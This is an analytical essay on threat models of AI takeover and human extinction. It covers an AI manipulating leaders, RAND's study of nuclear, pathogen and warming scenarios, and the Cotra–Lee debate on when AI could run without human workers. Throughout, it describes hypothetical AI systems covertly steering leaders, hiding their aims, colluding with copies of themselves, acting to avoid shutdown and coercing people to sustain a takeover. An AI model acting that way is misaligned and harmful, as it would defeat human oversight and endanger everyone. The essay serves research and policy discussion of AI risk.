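Bengio and colleagues think an AI might not need to win over many people. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, it could influence the leaders, who would direct everyone below them. A dictator, for example, might help the AI in return for technological or political advantages. Soldiers, engineers and builders would then follow orders as usual, without having to be loyal to the AI or even know it was involved.

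Lee's example of Leo Szilard partly supports this, since Szilard had to persuade very few of the people who later built the bomb. But he did not control what happened next. An AI that persuaded a leader once would face the same difficulty and have to keep persuading him or his successors as new decisions came up.

Knowing the subject may only partly protect a leader from AI persuasion. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI beat the humans by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. But these participants had little at stake, and nobody else argued the other side.

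A president normally hears from ministers, generals and political rivals, some of whom would lose from a bad decision and so have good reason to argue against it. Their advice is most useful when they reach their views independently. If they all consult the same AI model, its bias could reach the president through several people who seem to agree.

Leaders also need someone to check the facts, because people are bad at detecting falsehoods in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought it had lied. Staff can check figures against original records and confirm unusual orders by phone or in person. But these checks would not catch an AI that said nothing false and nudged a leader towards one of two reasonable options, a subtle form of manipulation that Bengio and colleagues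 suggest.

Another AI could help by arguing the opposite case as quickly as the first. Bengio and colleagues propose a different check, an AI with no goals of its own that predicts the consequences of an action and blocks it if the risk is too high. They also warn that AI systems might collude against humans if this helped each reach its goals. Copies of the same system are especially likely to share goals, so a second copy would be a poor check on the first.

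Each approach to a leader also carries a risk for the AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt to persuade someone may reveal part of the plan, and a suspicious president can order an intelligence service to investigate. The AI might reduce this risk by building trust for a long time before asking for anything. It might also accept the risk if it expected its developers to shut it down soon.

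These defences are weakest under a dictator, who can dismiss rival advisers and punish officials for bringing bad news. One deceived ruler could order an attack that killed millions, so an AI would need to persuade very few people to cause mass harm this way. Permanently disempowering humanity would take much longer. The AI could use its influence to get more data centres, weaker regulation and more robots, but it would have to keep that influence through elections, coups and deaths until people could no longer reverse these changes. If the AI aimed for extinction, the ruler and everyone who obeyed him would die too, so it would have to hide the purpose of its advice from all of them until it was too late to stop.

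## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

An AI that had won over a ruler would still need a way to kill everyone on Earth. In May 2025, RAND, a US research organisation best known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report, by Vermeer (a physical scientist), Lathrop (an engineer) and Moon (a mathematician), examines whether such a way exists and what an AI would need to use it.

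RAND's researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. The team then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone.

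One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but three failed scenarios would not prove it, because the team might have missed a method. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that only might work is not enough.

The team considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. It also declined to estimate a probability. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but he and his colleagues doubted that such figures help anyone make policy.

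The study counted only the death of every human as extinction. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was "not enough", and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. RAND has studied other outcomes separately. In a review for the US government, RAND (2024) covered AI as one of six catastrophic threats, alongside hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. For RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Moon helped to model how humans could permanently lose the ability to make their own collective decisions.

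### Nuclear war

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer argues that even if an AI could launch them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. People are too numerous and spread out to target directly. Even the most damaging choice of targets would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

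This reasoning depends on the number of warheads and the distribution of people, so improvements in AI do not weaken it. But not everyone accepts it. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in the medical journal The Lancet that treats nuclear war as a possible but unlikely cause of extinction this century.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team also examined three ways an AI might start a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with misleading messages about an enemy or with false technical data. Or, if safeguards became weak, an AI might gain unauthorised control of the weapons through computer networks.

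None of these routes requires an AI to build anything. The missiles already exist, and crews maintain them and train to launch them on a valid order. An AI that deceived a leader into ordering a launch would not need to recruit the crews. They could refuse, but they would have little time to decide and might see nothing wrong with the order.

### Pathogens

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The table shows how many would survive at other death rates, assuming a population of 8.2 billion.

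| Share of all people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could rebuild the human population, so humanity could continue even if only one person in a million survived.

The team thought someone could probably engineer a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected. Infecting everyone would be harder, because communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening. If one person in a thousand lived in a community that isolated itself in time, about 8 million people would survive, however lethal the disease was.

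Isolated communities would also be better able to recover than scattered survivors. At a death rate of 99.99 percent, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, who might never find anyone else. An island that kept the disease out would still have its families, its farmers and perhaps a doctor.

A disease could also lead to extinction without directly killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, describes an extinction-level catastrophe as one that kills virtually everyone and leaves the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the RAND team makes the related point that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Extinction might take a long time this way, though, which would give the survivors a chance to adapt.

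To kill the remaining people itself, an AI would have to find and attack the isolated communities after most of the workforce had died. The team expected that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then. The team could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

An AI without robots would also need skilled people to obtain, produce and release a pathogen. Some of them would have to help knowingly, unless the AI could disguise the purpose of every step.

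### Deliberate warming

Deliberate warming of the planet was the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer argues that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic humans produce each year, would by his estimate leave no habitable place on Earth.

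The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it. The scenario therefore shows that a means of extinction may exist, but not that an AI could use it.

The amount of industry required is a serious obstacle. If 300 megatons were needed, a secret industry that made one megaton a year would take 300 years. To finish in ten years, it would have to make 30 megatons a year. Lee doubted that an AI could hide a single factory for killer robots from local officials and its own staff, and an entire chemical industry would be much harder to hide.

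A cover story might keep the workers from learning what the plants were for, but the AI would also have to hide the gas from international monitoring. Governments that detected the gas could close the plants before the total became lethal. They would need to act early, because the gas already in the air would stay there.

### The four requirements

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon used these scenarios to identify four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. They concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. An AI with only digital control could at least partly meet the first three requirements, because software or people could supply what it lacks.

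| Requirement | Could an AI without robots meet it? |
|---|---|
| An objective of extinction | Yes. A goal takes no physical work, and it could come from faulty training or from a malicious user |
| Control of key physical systems | Partly. Software can operate some equipment, and people who obey or believe the AI could operate more |
| Persuading people and avoiding detection | Uncertain. Experiments show brief influence over opinions and small acts, but not years of secret help |
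| Operating without human maintainers | No. Human workers cannot meet a need that arises because they are dead |

An AI would find it easiest to gain control of physical systems where an organisation, such as a nuclear force, already exists to do the work. An industry large enough to overheat the planet would need new plants, suppliers and transport, and each of these would bring in more people who might ask questions.

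RAND's scenarios require an AI with the objective of causing extinction, and Vermeer says none of them could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic behaviour does not require malevolence, since a system could seek resources or continued operation as a step towards some other goal. The two positions are compatible if the AI decides that killing everyone would help it achieve that other goal, because it would then have the objective RAND describes without hating people.

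The need to operate without human maintainers appears to be the strongest protection against an AI that has no robots, since only what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI would meet it. Deliberate warming may be an exception. The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities for that scenario: organising large-scale chemical production, concealing it, and having the objective. The list omits surviving without human maintainers, which makes sense because gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI's servers failed. Vermeer nevertheless applies all four requirements to every scenario. If the shorter list is right, an AI could in principle cause extinction using only human labour, but only in the scenario that needs the most labour and the longest concealment.

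The report also covers combinations of methods, in which no single method would have to kill everyone. But to use a second method against the survivors of the first, an AI would still have to be running and have working equipment or living helpers.

### Takeover first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied to RAND in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that RAND's team gave no reason why a future AI would use only the three methods they studied, and that people cannot predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are.

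This is a fair criticism of any claim that the study proved extinction to be nearly impossible. But it would apply equally to a study of thirty methods, and it provides no evidence that another method exists. One reader of the post suggested starting by describing a strategy that RAND had missed.

The Observatory does go on to describe one. It argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that the attackers needed to kill only about 0.01 percent of the population to gain control. An AI might gain control of the world in a similar way, or by manipulating what people believe, and it could hire people for any physical tasks. Once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

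The Rotterdam example leaves out most of what Germany used to win. The bombing was part of an invasion by an army already in the country. Bombers could have destroyed more cities, and after the surrender soldiers and police enforced the occupation. An AI that could destroy a city might frighten a government into surrendering, but it would then need people or machines to enforce its orders. The occupation also ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany. That is less reassuring than it first appears, because an AI that controlled every country would have no foreign army to face, but the argument depends on showing that an AI could gain such control.

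If an AI took over, RAND's requirements would be much easier to meet. It would have less need to hide, because nobody could stop it. It could order people to operate factories and weapons. Most importantly, it could keep workers alive while they built the machines that would replace them, and cause extinction only when it no longer needed human maintainers. The AI would still have to meet this last requirement, but it could take as long as its control lasted.

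After a takeover, an AI might not need to aim for extinction to cause it. According to The Sociable, the team thought that warming severe enough to cause extinction could not be unintentional, because someone would have to hide it from human observers. Nobody would have to hide it after a takeover, so an AI whose only goal was industrial output could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, provided its machines could keep running without people.

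The Observatory has therefore found a real gap in RAND's conclusion about extinction. RAND considered whether an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist, and the Observatory describes an AI that removes this freedom first. But the reply does not show how an AI without robots would take over. It also shifts the question from extinction to permanent disempowerment, which RAND did not study.

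The capabilities that matter for this question are also different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Its partial list of relevant capabilities includes planning, deception, persuasion and copying itself. Nothing on the list requires a robot, and an event can meet the definition without anyone dying. An AI could therefore cause a loss of control without the objective of killing everyone or the ability to survive without human workers, both of which RAND thinks extinction requires.

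Such a loss of control would not necessarily let an AI do whatever it liked. A comment below the Observatory's post argues that something with control over a population can, by definition, do anything it wants, including ordering some people to kill others. Past genocides show that some people will obey such orders. But Arendt argued that rulers depend on people continuing to obey. People who accept an AI's economic policy might still refuse to help it kill their neighbours. Extinction would also require the killers to die, and an AI that still needed people for physical work could lose power by giving an order that revealed this to them.

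The Observatory also criticises the team for saying an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, when it could hire or persuade people. This criticism seems partly mistaken, since the wording The Sociable quotes allows either "the assistance of humans" or capable robots. An AI would need robots once too few people were left to help.

### What the study implies for mass harm

In RAND's study, humanity would count as surviving a pandemic that killed 99.99 percent of people, or about 8.2 billion. Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by an AI would be "cataclysmic". His conclusion that extinction would be very hard to cause therefore does not apply to disasters that are far smaller but still worse than any in history.

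Mass harm requires much less of an AI than extinction does. The AI does not need to intend extinction, because a more limited goal, a mistake or a malicious user could be enough. It does not need to reach isolated communities. It can stop working once the damage is done, so it does not need to operate without human maintenance, which is the one of RAND's four requirements that an AI without robots cannot meet. It still needs some control over physical systems, perhaps only one, and may need to deceive people, perhaps only briefly.

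But the study does not show that mass harm is likely. To test whether nuclear weapons could kill everyone, the team imagined an AI that had "somehow acquired" the ability to launch all of them. That assumption is useful for studying extinction, but it leaves out how the AI would get the weapons or persuade people to use them, which is the step that matters most for mass harm.

According to *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the RAND team regarded deception of people with authority over nuclear weapons and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks. It also thought various human actors could plausibly attack with a new pathogen in the future. Of these routes, deceiving the people with authority over nuclear weapons best fits a scenario in which AI is delegated only digital work.

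*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report that Vermeer also co-wrote, describes four sessions in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so uncertainty about the attacker could delay a response or direct it at the wrong target.

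These are the opinions of people responding to an invented attack, so they are little evidence of how likely one is. The attack was also partly physical, because RAND's scenario gave the AI control of robots and drones as well as the systems that run water and power supplies. But identifying the attacker would be about as hard without the robots, and a government that retaliated against the wrong country could do more damage than the original attack.

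Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on gases that heat the planet, and better monitoring for pandemics. Like Lee's proposals for physical infrastructure, these measures would help regardless of an AI's goals. He also supports AI safety research, partly because it could prevent harms that are smaller than extinction but more certain to occur.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing in Scientific American that people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Observatory considers RAND's approach irresponsible. Vermeer's argument is hard to assess without an estimate of how likely extinction is, and his team chose not to give one. He also weighs the benefits of AI against extinction alone, while a decision about whether to continue would have to account for disasters that leave survivors.

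## Whether AI could keep running without human workers: the Cotra and Lee debate

RAND concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction unless it could operate without human maintainers. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes a similar point in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power stations, make the spare parts and build the chips, so an AI that killed everyone today would probably kill itself too.

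Lee made much the same case in Understanding AI in 2023. He wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI connected to it. He did not think robots could prevent this, because few if any could fix an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and the robots also needed people to repair them.

Under this upkeep argument, an AI that wants to survive has a reason to wait until machines can replace the people it depends on. The protection lasts only as long as that wait, which Cotra thinks will probably be less than ten years. Lee's best guess is fifty years.

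### From the data centre to the mine

If everyone died, different parts of the system that supports AI would fail at very different speeds.

| Link | What people do | What would happen without them |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Run power stations and repair lines | Most of the supply would probably fail within days or weeks |
| Data centre | Replace failed servers, cables and cooling equipment | The number of working machines would shrink steadily |
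| Chip factory | Adjust and repair very complicated equipment | No new chips would arrive as the old ones wore out |
| Mine | Dig and ship quartz, copper and other materials | Factories would eventually use up their stocks |

The grid is the most urgent problem, but chips are probably the hardest to replace. AI Impacts says that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, lasts about five to seven years. If the average is six years, a data centre with a million GPUs would need to replace about 170,000 a year. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, can carry out each step in making them. Much of what their engineers know comes from apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

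Each of these links depends on others. Cotra, Lee and their moderator, Clara Collier, discussed how far back the chain goes. Collier found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Lee mentioned loggers, people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre optic cables, and people who move through crawl spaces to connect them. If a factory needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the work.

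Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number over time. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and these could help. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online essay, uses them to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machinery.

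In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate the workforce for one part of the supply chain that an AI would need to run without people, the factories that assemble robots. They calculate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to work in them. If today's AI depends on 30 million people, 120,000 is only 0.4 percent of that. But the estimate leaves out everyone who makes the motors, gears, batteries and steel, and an AI would have to replace them too.

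### Cotra's definition and the two forecasts

Cotra works at METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined self-sufficient AI in January 2026 as a population of AI systems and supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

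This definition is demanding because the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running. They could at first make more copies of themselves by using their existing chips more efficiently, but they would then have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, turn the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power plants. They would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from their own industry, and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

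The definition also depends on what people have already handed over to machines. Suppose an AI could run a power station by operating robots, but people still run all the power stations. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to save the grid. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work.

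| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Possible | Implausible |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Implausible |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10 percent |
| Median | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10 to 20 percent |

These forecasts are most relevant to extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also stop running. They matter less for mass harm, which can leave most of the workforce alive. Cotra concedes it is plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. So even if Lee is right about the fifty years, that would do little to reassure someone worried about permanent disempowerment.

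Cotra's forecast depends partly on the order in which she expects AI to automate different kinds of work. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she describes three thresholds that machines could pass in any industry. At adequacy, they can make some progress without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would speed it up, as it already would in chess. She writes that no major industry had ever reached even adequacy, since tractors, for example, would sit idle if nobody worked on farms.

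She expects AI research to pass these thresholds first, reaching adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. That adds up to about five years, leaving roughly another five for the physical work if self-sufficient AI has even odds of arriving by early 2036. She thinks the resulting AI systems would learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than current systems need. The main remaining task would be making enough robots and other machines for them to operate.

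Lee told Cotra he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough bodies to use them.

### Robot hands and working lives

Cotra thinks that humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because they have bad software. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a serious problem too. A robot can learn to dance fairly easily, because dancing is "just physics", but to pick up something fragile it has to apply exactly the right force. The human hand can do this because it has many touch sensors and moves very precisely.

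Cotra and Lee also discussed an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. According to Collier's summary, engineers lack the data to train robots on the signals behind human dexterity because they do not yet have sensors that could record them. She added that robots might manage with different senses. Self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of their cameras, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

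Cloth is a good test for robots because it is soft and slips. According to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a robot separating two pieces of fabric can distort them if it uses too much force and fail to grip them if it uses too little. Robots from a Chinese company are already in garment factories, so engineers are at least working on tasks of this kind.

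Better hands also make robots harder to manufacture. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and that if the whole industry copied this design, the number of precision gears in each robot could triple or more. But they note that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which supports Cotra's view that better software can make up for poor hands. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

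He worries more about how long robots last. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years.

The number of robots at work is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts five years, about 50 million will be working at any time. If each lasts only a week, fewer than 200,000 will be working. Repairs would make robots last longer, but an AI without people would need other robots that could do the repairs, such as fixing a broken elbow joint.

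Digit, a robot made by Agility Robotics, has the longest working record, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). The company says that Digits have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites and have moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at one warehouse with an accuracy of around 98 percent. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 32 years of full-time human work, which is very little for a whole fleet. An accuracy of 98 percent would mean about 2,000 mistakes in 100,000 boxes. In a warehouse a person can pick up a dropped box, but the same error rate would be much more serious for a robot repairing a high-voltage line with nobody to help.

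Humanoid robots are also entering car factories, but Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that people there are still faster. Experts in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) warn that the robots may not bring the efficiency gains their supporters promise. So far, Lee seems right that robot bodies and brains together fall well short of a human worker, but this evidence does not show how much of the shortfall better software could remove.

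### How fast the number of robots is growing

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturers can predict how costs will fall once production takes off. But he thinks the trend has not really started, because nobody has yet built a robot that would replace a worker.

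The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. Shipments for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to later Counterpoint figures reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

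*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments alone at nearly twice Counterpoint's world total for the same six months.

Analysts also disagree about what the robots do. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, performances, research or producing training data. Only 13 percent were for manufacturing and 5 percent for warehouses and logistics, which would be about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Different definitions may explain some of this gap, but counting robots that serve and guide customers as commercial raises Counterpoint's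 figure only to 37 percent.

Lee said in the debate that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even "not amazing" ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, the increase in 2026 supports Cotra's side. But Lee was picturing cheap, reliable robots taking over more and more jobs, and a robot rented for a show is not much evidence of this. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, parks and public places.

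Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on whether robots become useful. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects annual humanoid shipments to pass 510,000. Reaching that from 50,000 in 2026 would require shipments to double about every 14 months, which is much slower than their recent growth. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots can do most manual work by the end of 2027 and demand surges. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

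Factory construction times and the supply of precision reducers would limit robot production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Precision reducers are the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, they would supply only about 500,000 robots a year. Manufacturers can increase this number, since reducers are far easier to make than computer chips, but it would take time.

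Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. The faster scenario could reach that range sooner. If output reached 10 million a year in 2030 and doubled each year, manufacturers would have made 150 million robots by the end of 2033. But this scenario assumes a working robot, which Lee thinks doesn't exist yet, and the total would be much less useful if the early robots wore out quickly.

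Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though as far as he could tell they needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars now work too, and he expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless.

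Starship may be a poor guide to a robot that could do almost any manual job, because delivering lunches earns little money. The potential market for such a robot is enormous, and Denain and Rivière found that sudden demand sped up production in past cases. US output of synthetic rubber, for example, was flat before the Second World War and then more than quadrupled each year. Even with wartime urgency, though, the industry took four years to build.

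### What engineers know and manuals leave out

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings prevent problems on particular machines, and they may never have written this down. An AI that had read every textbook and had perfect robots might still not know how to run the factories, because it would lack the same knowledge.

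Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems to do those workers' jobs because it is profitable, so the AI would have the knowledge before anyone disappeared. She also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover that knowledge by reading, experimenting, and doing the job badly at first and improving.

Lee questioned how much money the first approach would make. He suggested that most routine tasks in a chip factory are probably automated already, and that a factory would not necessarily run much faster without its staff. Cotra replied that demand for AI chips would soon exceed what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could supply, and that companies would want many more factories than they had experts to run. Lee agreed that people would try to automate the work for this reason.

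Cotra's point also weakens one of AI Impacts's arguments. AI Impacts says an AI could not be confident of surviving alone unless it had tested its ability to make chips and maintain a power grid, and that people would notice the tests. This would be true of an AI that began making chips in secret. But if companies were using AI systems to run chip factories without staff, the AI could do its tests openly, and its owners would welcome each success.

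The last few jobs might still be difficult to automate. A company gains little from replacing the one person who understands an obscure old machine, but an AI that lost that person might find that a whole production line depended on the machine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these many uncommon tasks, just as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and answer history questions from the same broad training.

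### Routes that skip robots

Humanoid robots might not be necessary. Cotra suggests that AI systems far more capable than people could direct humans and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines AI eventually running inside something like bacteria, which would replicate in hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such an AI would need no chip factories or mines.

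Bacteria show that physics allows small machines that copy themselves, but not whether anyone could build such machines that also ran an AI, or how long it would take to learn how. Lee wrote in Understanding AI in 2023 that he had seen no meaningful progress since a major scientific review in 2006 found that nobody could reliably predict whether machines that build things atom by atom were feasible. If such machines are possible, he expects the first ones to need large laboratories, a lot of money and many skilled people.

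Lee does not rule this route out, and thinks enough intelligent AI systems would probably "figure something out" eventually. He compares a robot that matches the human body to an artificial bird. We have built aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to make a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. A cut finger heals, and engineers have no equivalent in steel and plastic. He thinks a completely different technology might work, but could take decades to develop.

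This disagreement is about how quickly very intelligent systems could invent things, and robot shipment figures cannot resolve it. Cotra says it is hard to show that this route is very unlikely. That is a reason to be less confident in Lee's fifty years, but weak support for any particular earlier date.

### People wearing cameras and earpieces

Long before robots can do everything, AI might be able to keep running with the help of people who wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them. Cotra suggested this would take a thousand unskilled workers, and Lee replied with an estimate of tens of millions of people.

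Much of this gap came from Cotra and Lee picturing different societies. Cotra explained that her thousands of people would work alongside millions of robots, handling leftover tasks like the person in an almost fully automated factory who moves something from one place to another. Lee seems to have been imagining people doing most of the physical work.

Lee still disagreed after Cotra explained this. He expects companies to use specialised robots for 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If AI now depends on 30 million people, automating 99 percent of their work would still leave work for 300,000. Reducing that to 3,000 would require automating 99.99 percent. Lee recalled that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to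 reach 99.99 percent.

The remaining work would also be scattered. Suppose an AI civilization had 20,000 mines, power stations, factories and other sites that each occasionally needed a person at short notice. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes at least four people working ordinary hours, so the sites would need more than 80,000 people, even if each person was busy for only a few minutes a day. A smaller AI population with fewer sites could manage with fewer people, which may be another reason Cotra's number is lower.

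Cotra thinks the exact number of workers an AI needs matters because it determines how many people the AI would have to get to cooperate. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough to sustain a takeover. A few hundred devoted chatbot users might then be a useful part of the workforce. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to keep much of a country's working population cooperating.

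The earpiece could also make it easier to replace anyone who refused. An engineer in a chip factory has bargaining power because few other people know how to fix the machine. If the AI knows how and only needs someone to do the physical work, it can dismiss the engineer and direct someone else. But a workforce of a thousand would have few people to spare. If ten of them controlled the only access to an important power station and stopped work together, the AI might have trouble getting replacements there in time.

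### One AI, a solar panel and two robots

Some people in online debates about AI takeover use a thought experiment to challenge the idea that an AI would need an automated economy before it could survive alone. In the scenario, everyone on Earth drops dead. One AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a single solar-powered chip and can operate two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and solar panels, each set of which can run another copy of the AI, and build more robots from salvaged parts.

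This AI would not need the grid or have to make a chip for a long time. Solar panels can last 30 years. Homes, warehouses and data centres contain enormous numbers of chips, and the robots could keep them cool and free of dust. For about $20,000, students have already made simple remotely operated robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. If one robot broke, another could repair it. The growing population would have decades to learn to make chips, and it could use simpler methods than today's. For example, it might fill huge warehouses with machines that draw circuits with electron beams, a method far too slow for a company that has to make a profit.

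One objection is that the grid would collapse within days and the AI would lose its power. That would stop an AI in an ordinary data centre, but not one that already has its own solar supply. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, so the robots would have to rewire them and add batteries, which a good electrical engineer could do with common parts. The number of panels needed is also plausible. If a chip uses 700 watts and a 400-watt panel averages a fifth of its maximum output over day and night, nine panels could power it, with batteries for the hours of darkness.

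The scenario's bigger assumption is that one chip could run such a capable AI. Today's most capable models run on many chips connected by fast networks. Under the same assumptions, an AI that needed a thousand chips would need thousands of panels, along with cooling and network equipment, and two robots might not be able to set it all up before the power failed. The scenario therefore becomes more plausible as AI models become more efficient.

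The lifetime of chips matters too. AI Impacts gives five to seven years, while supporters of the salvage scenario expect decades, especially for chips in storage. Even the shorter figure may be enough if chips last well while switched off. If each chip lasted six years in use, an AI that found ten times as many as it needed, and used a tenth of them at a time, could make the supply last sixty years.

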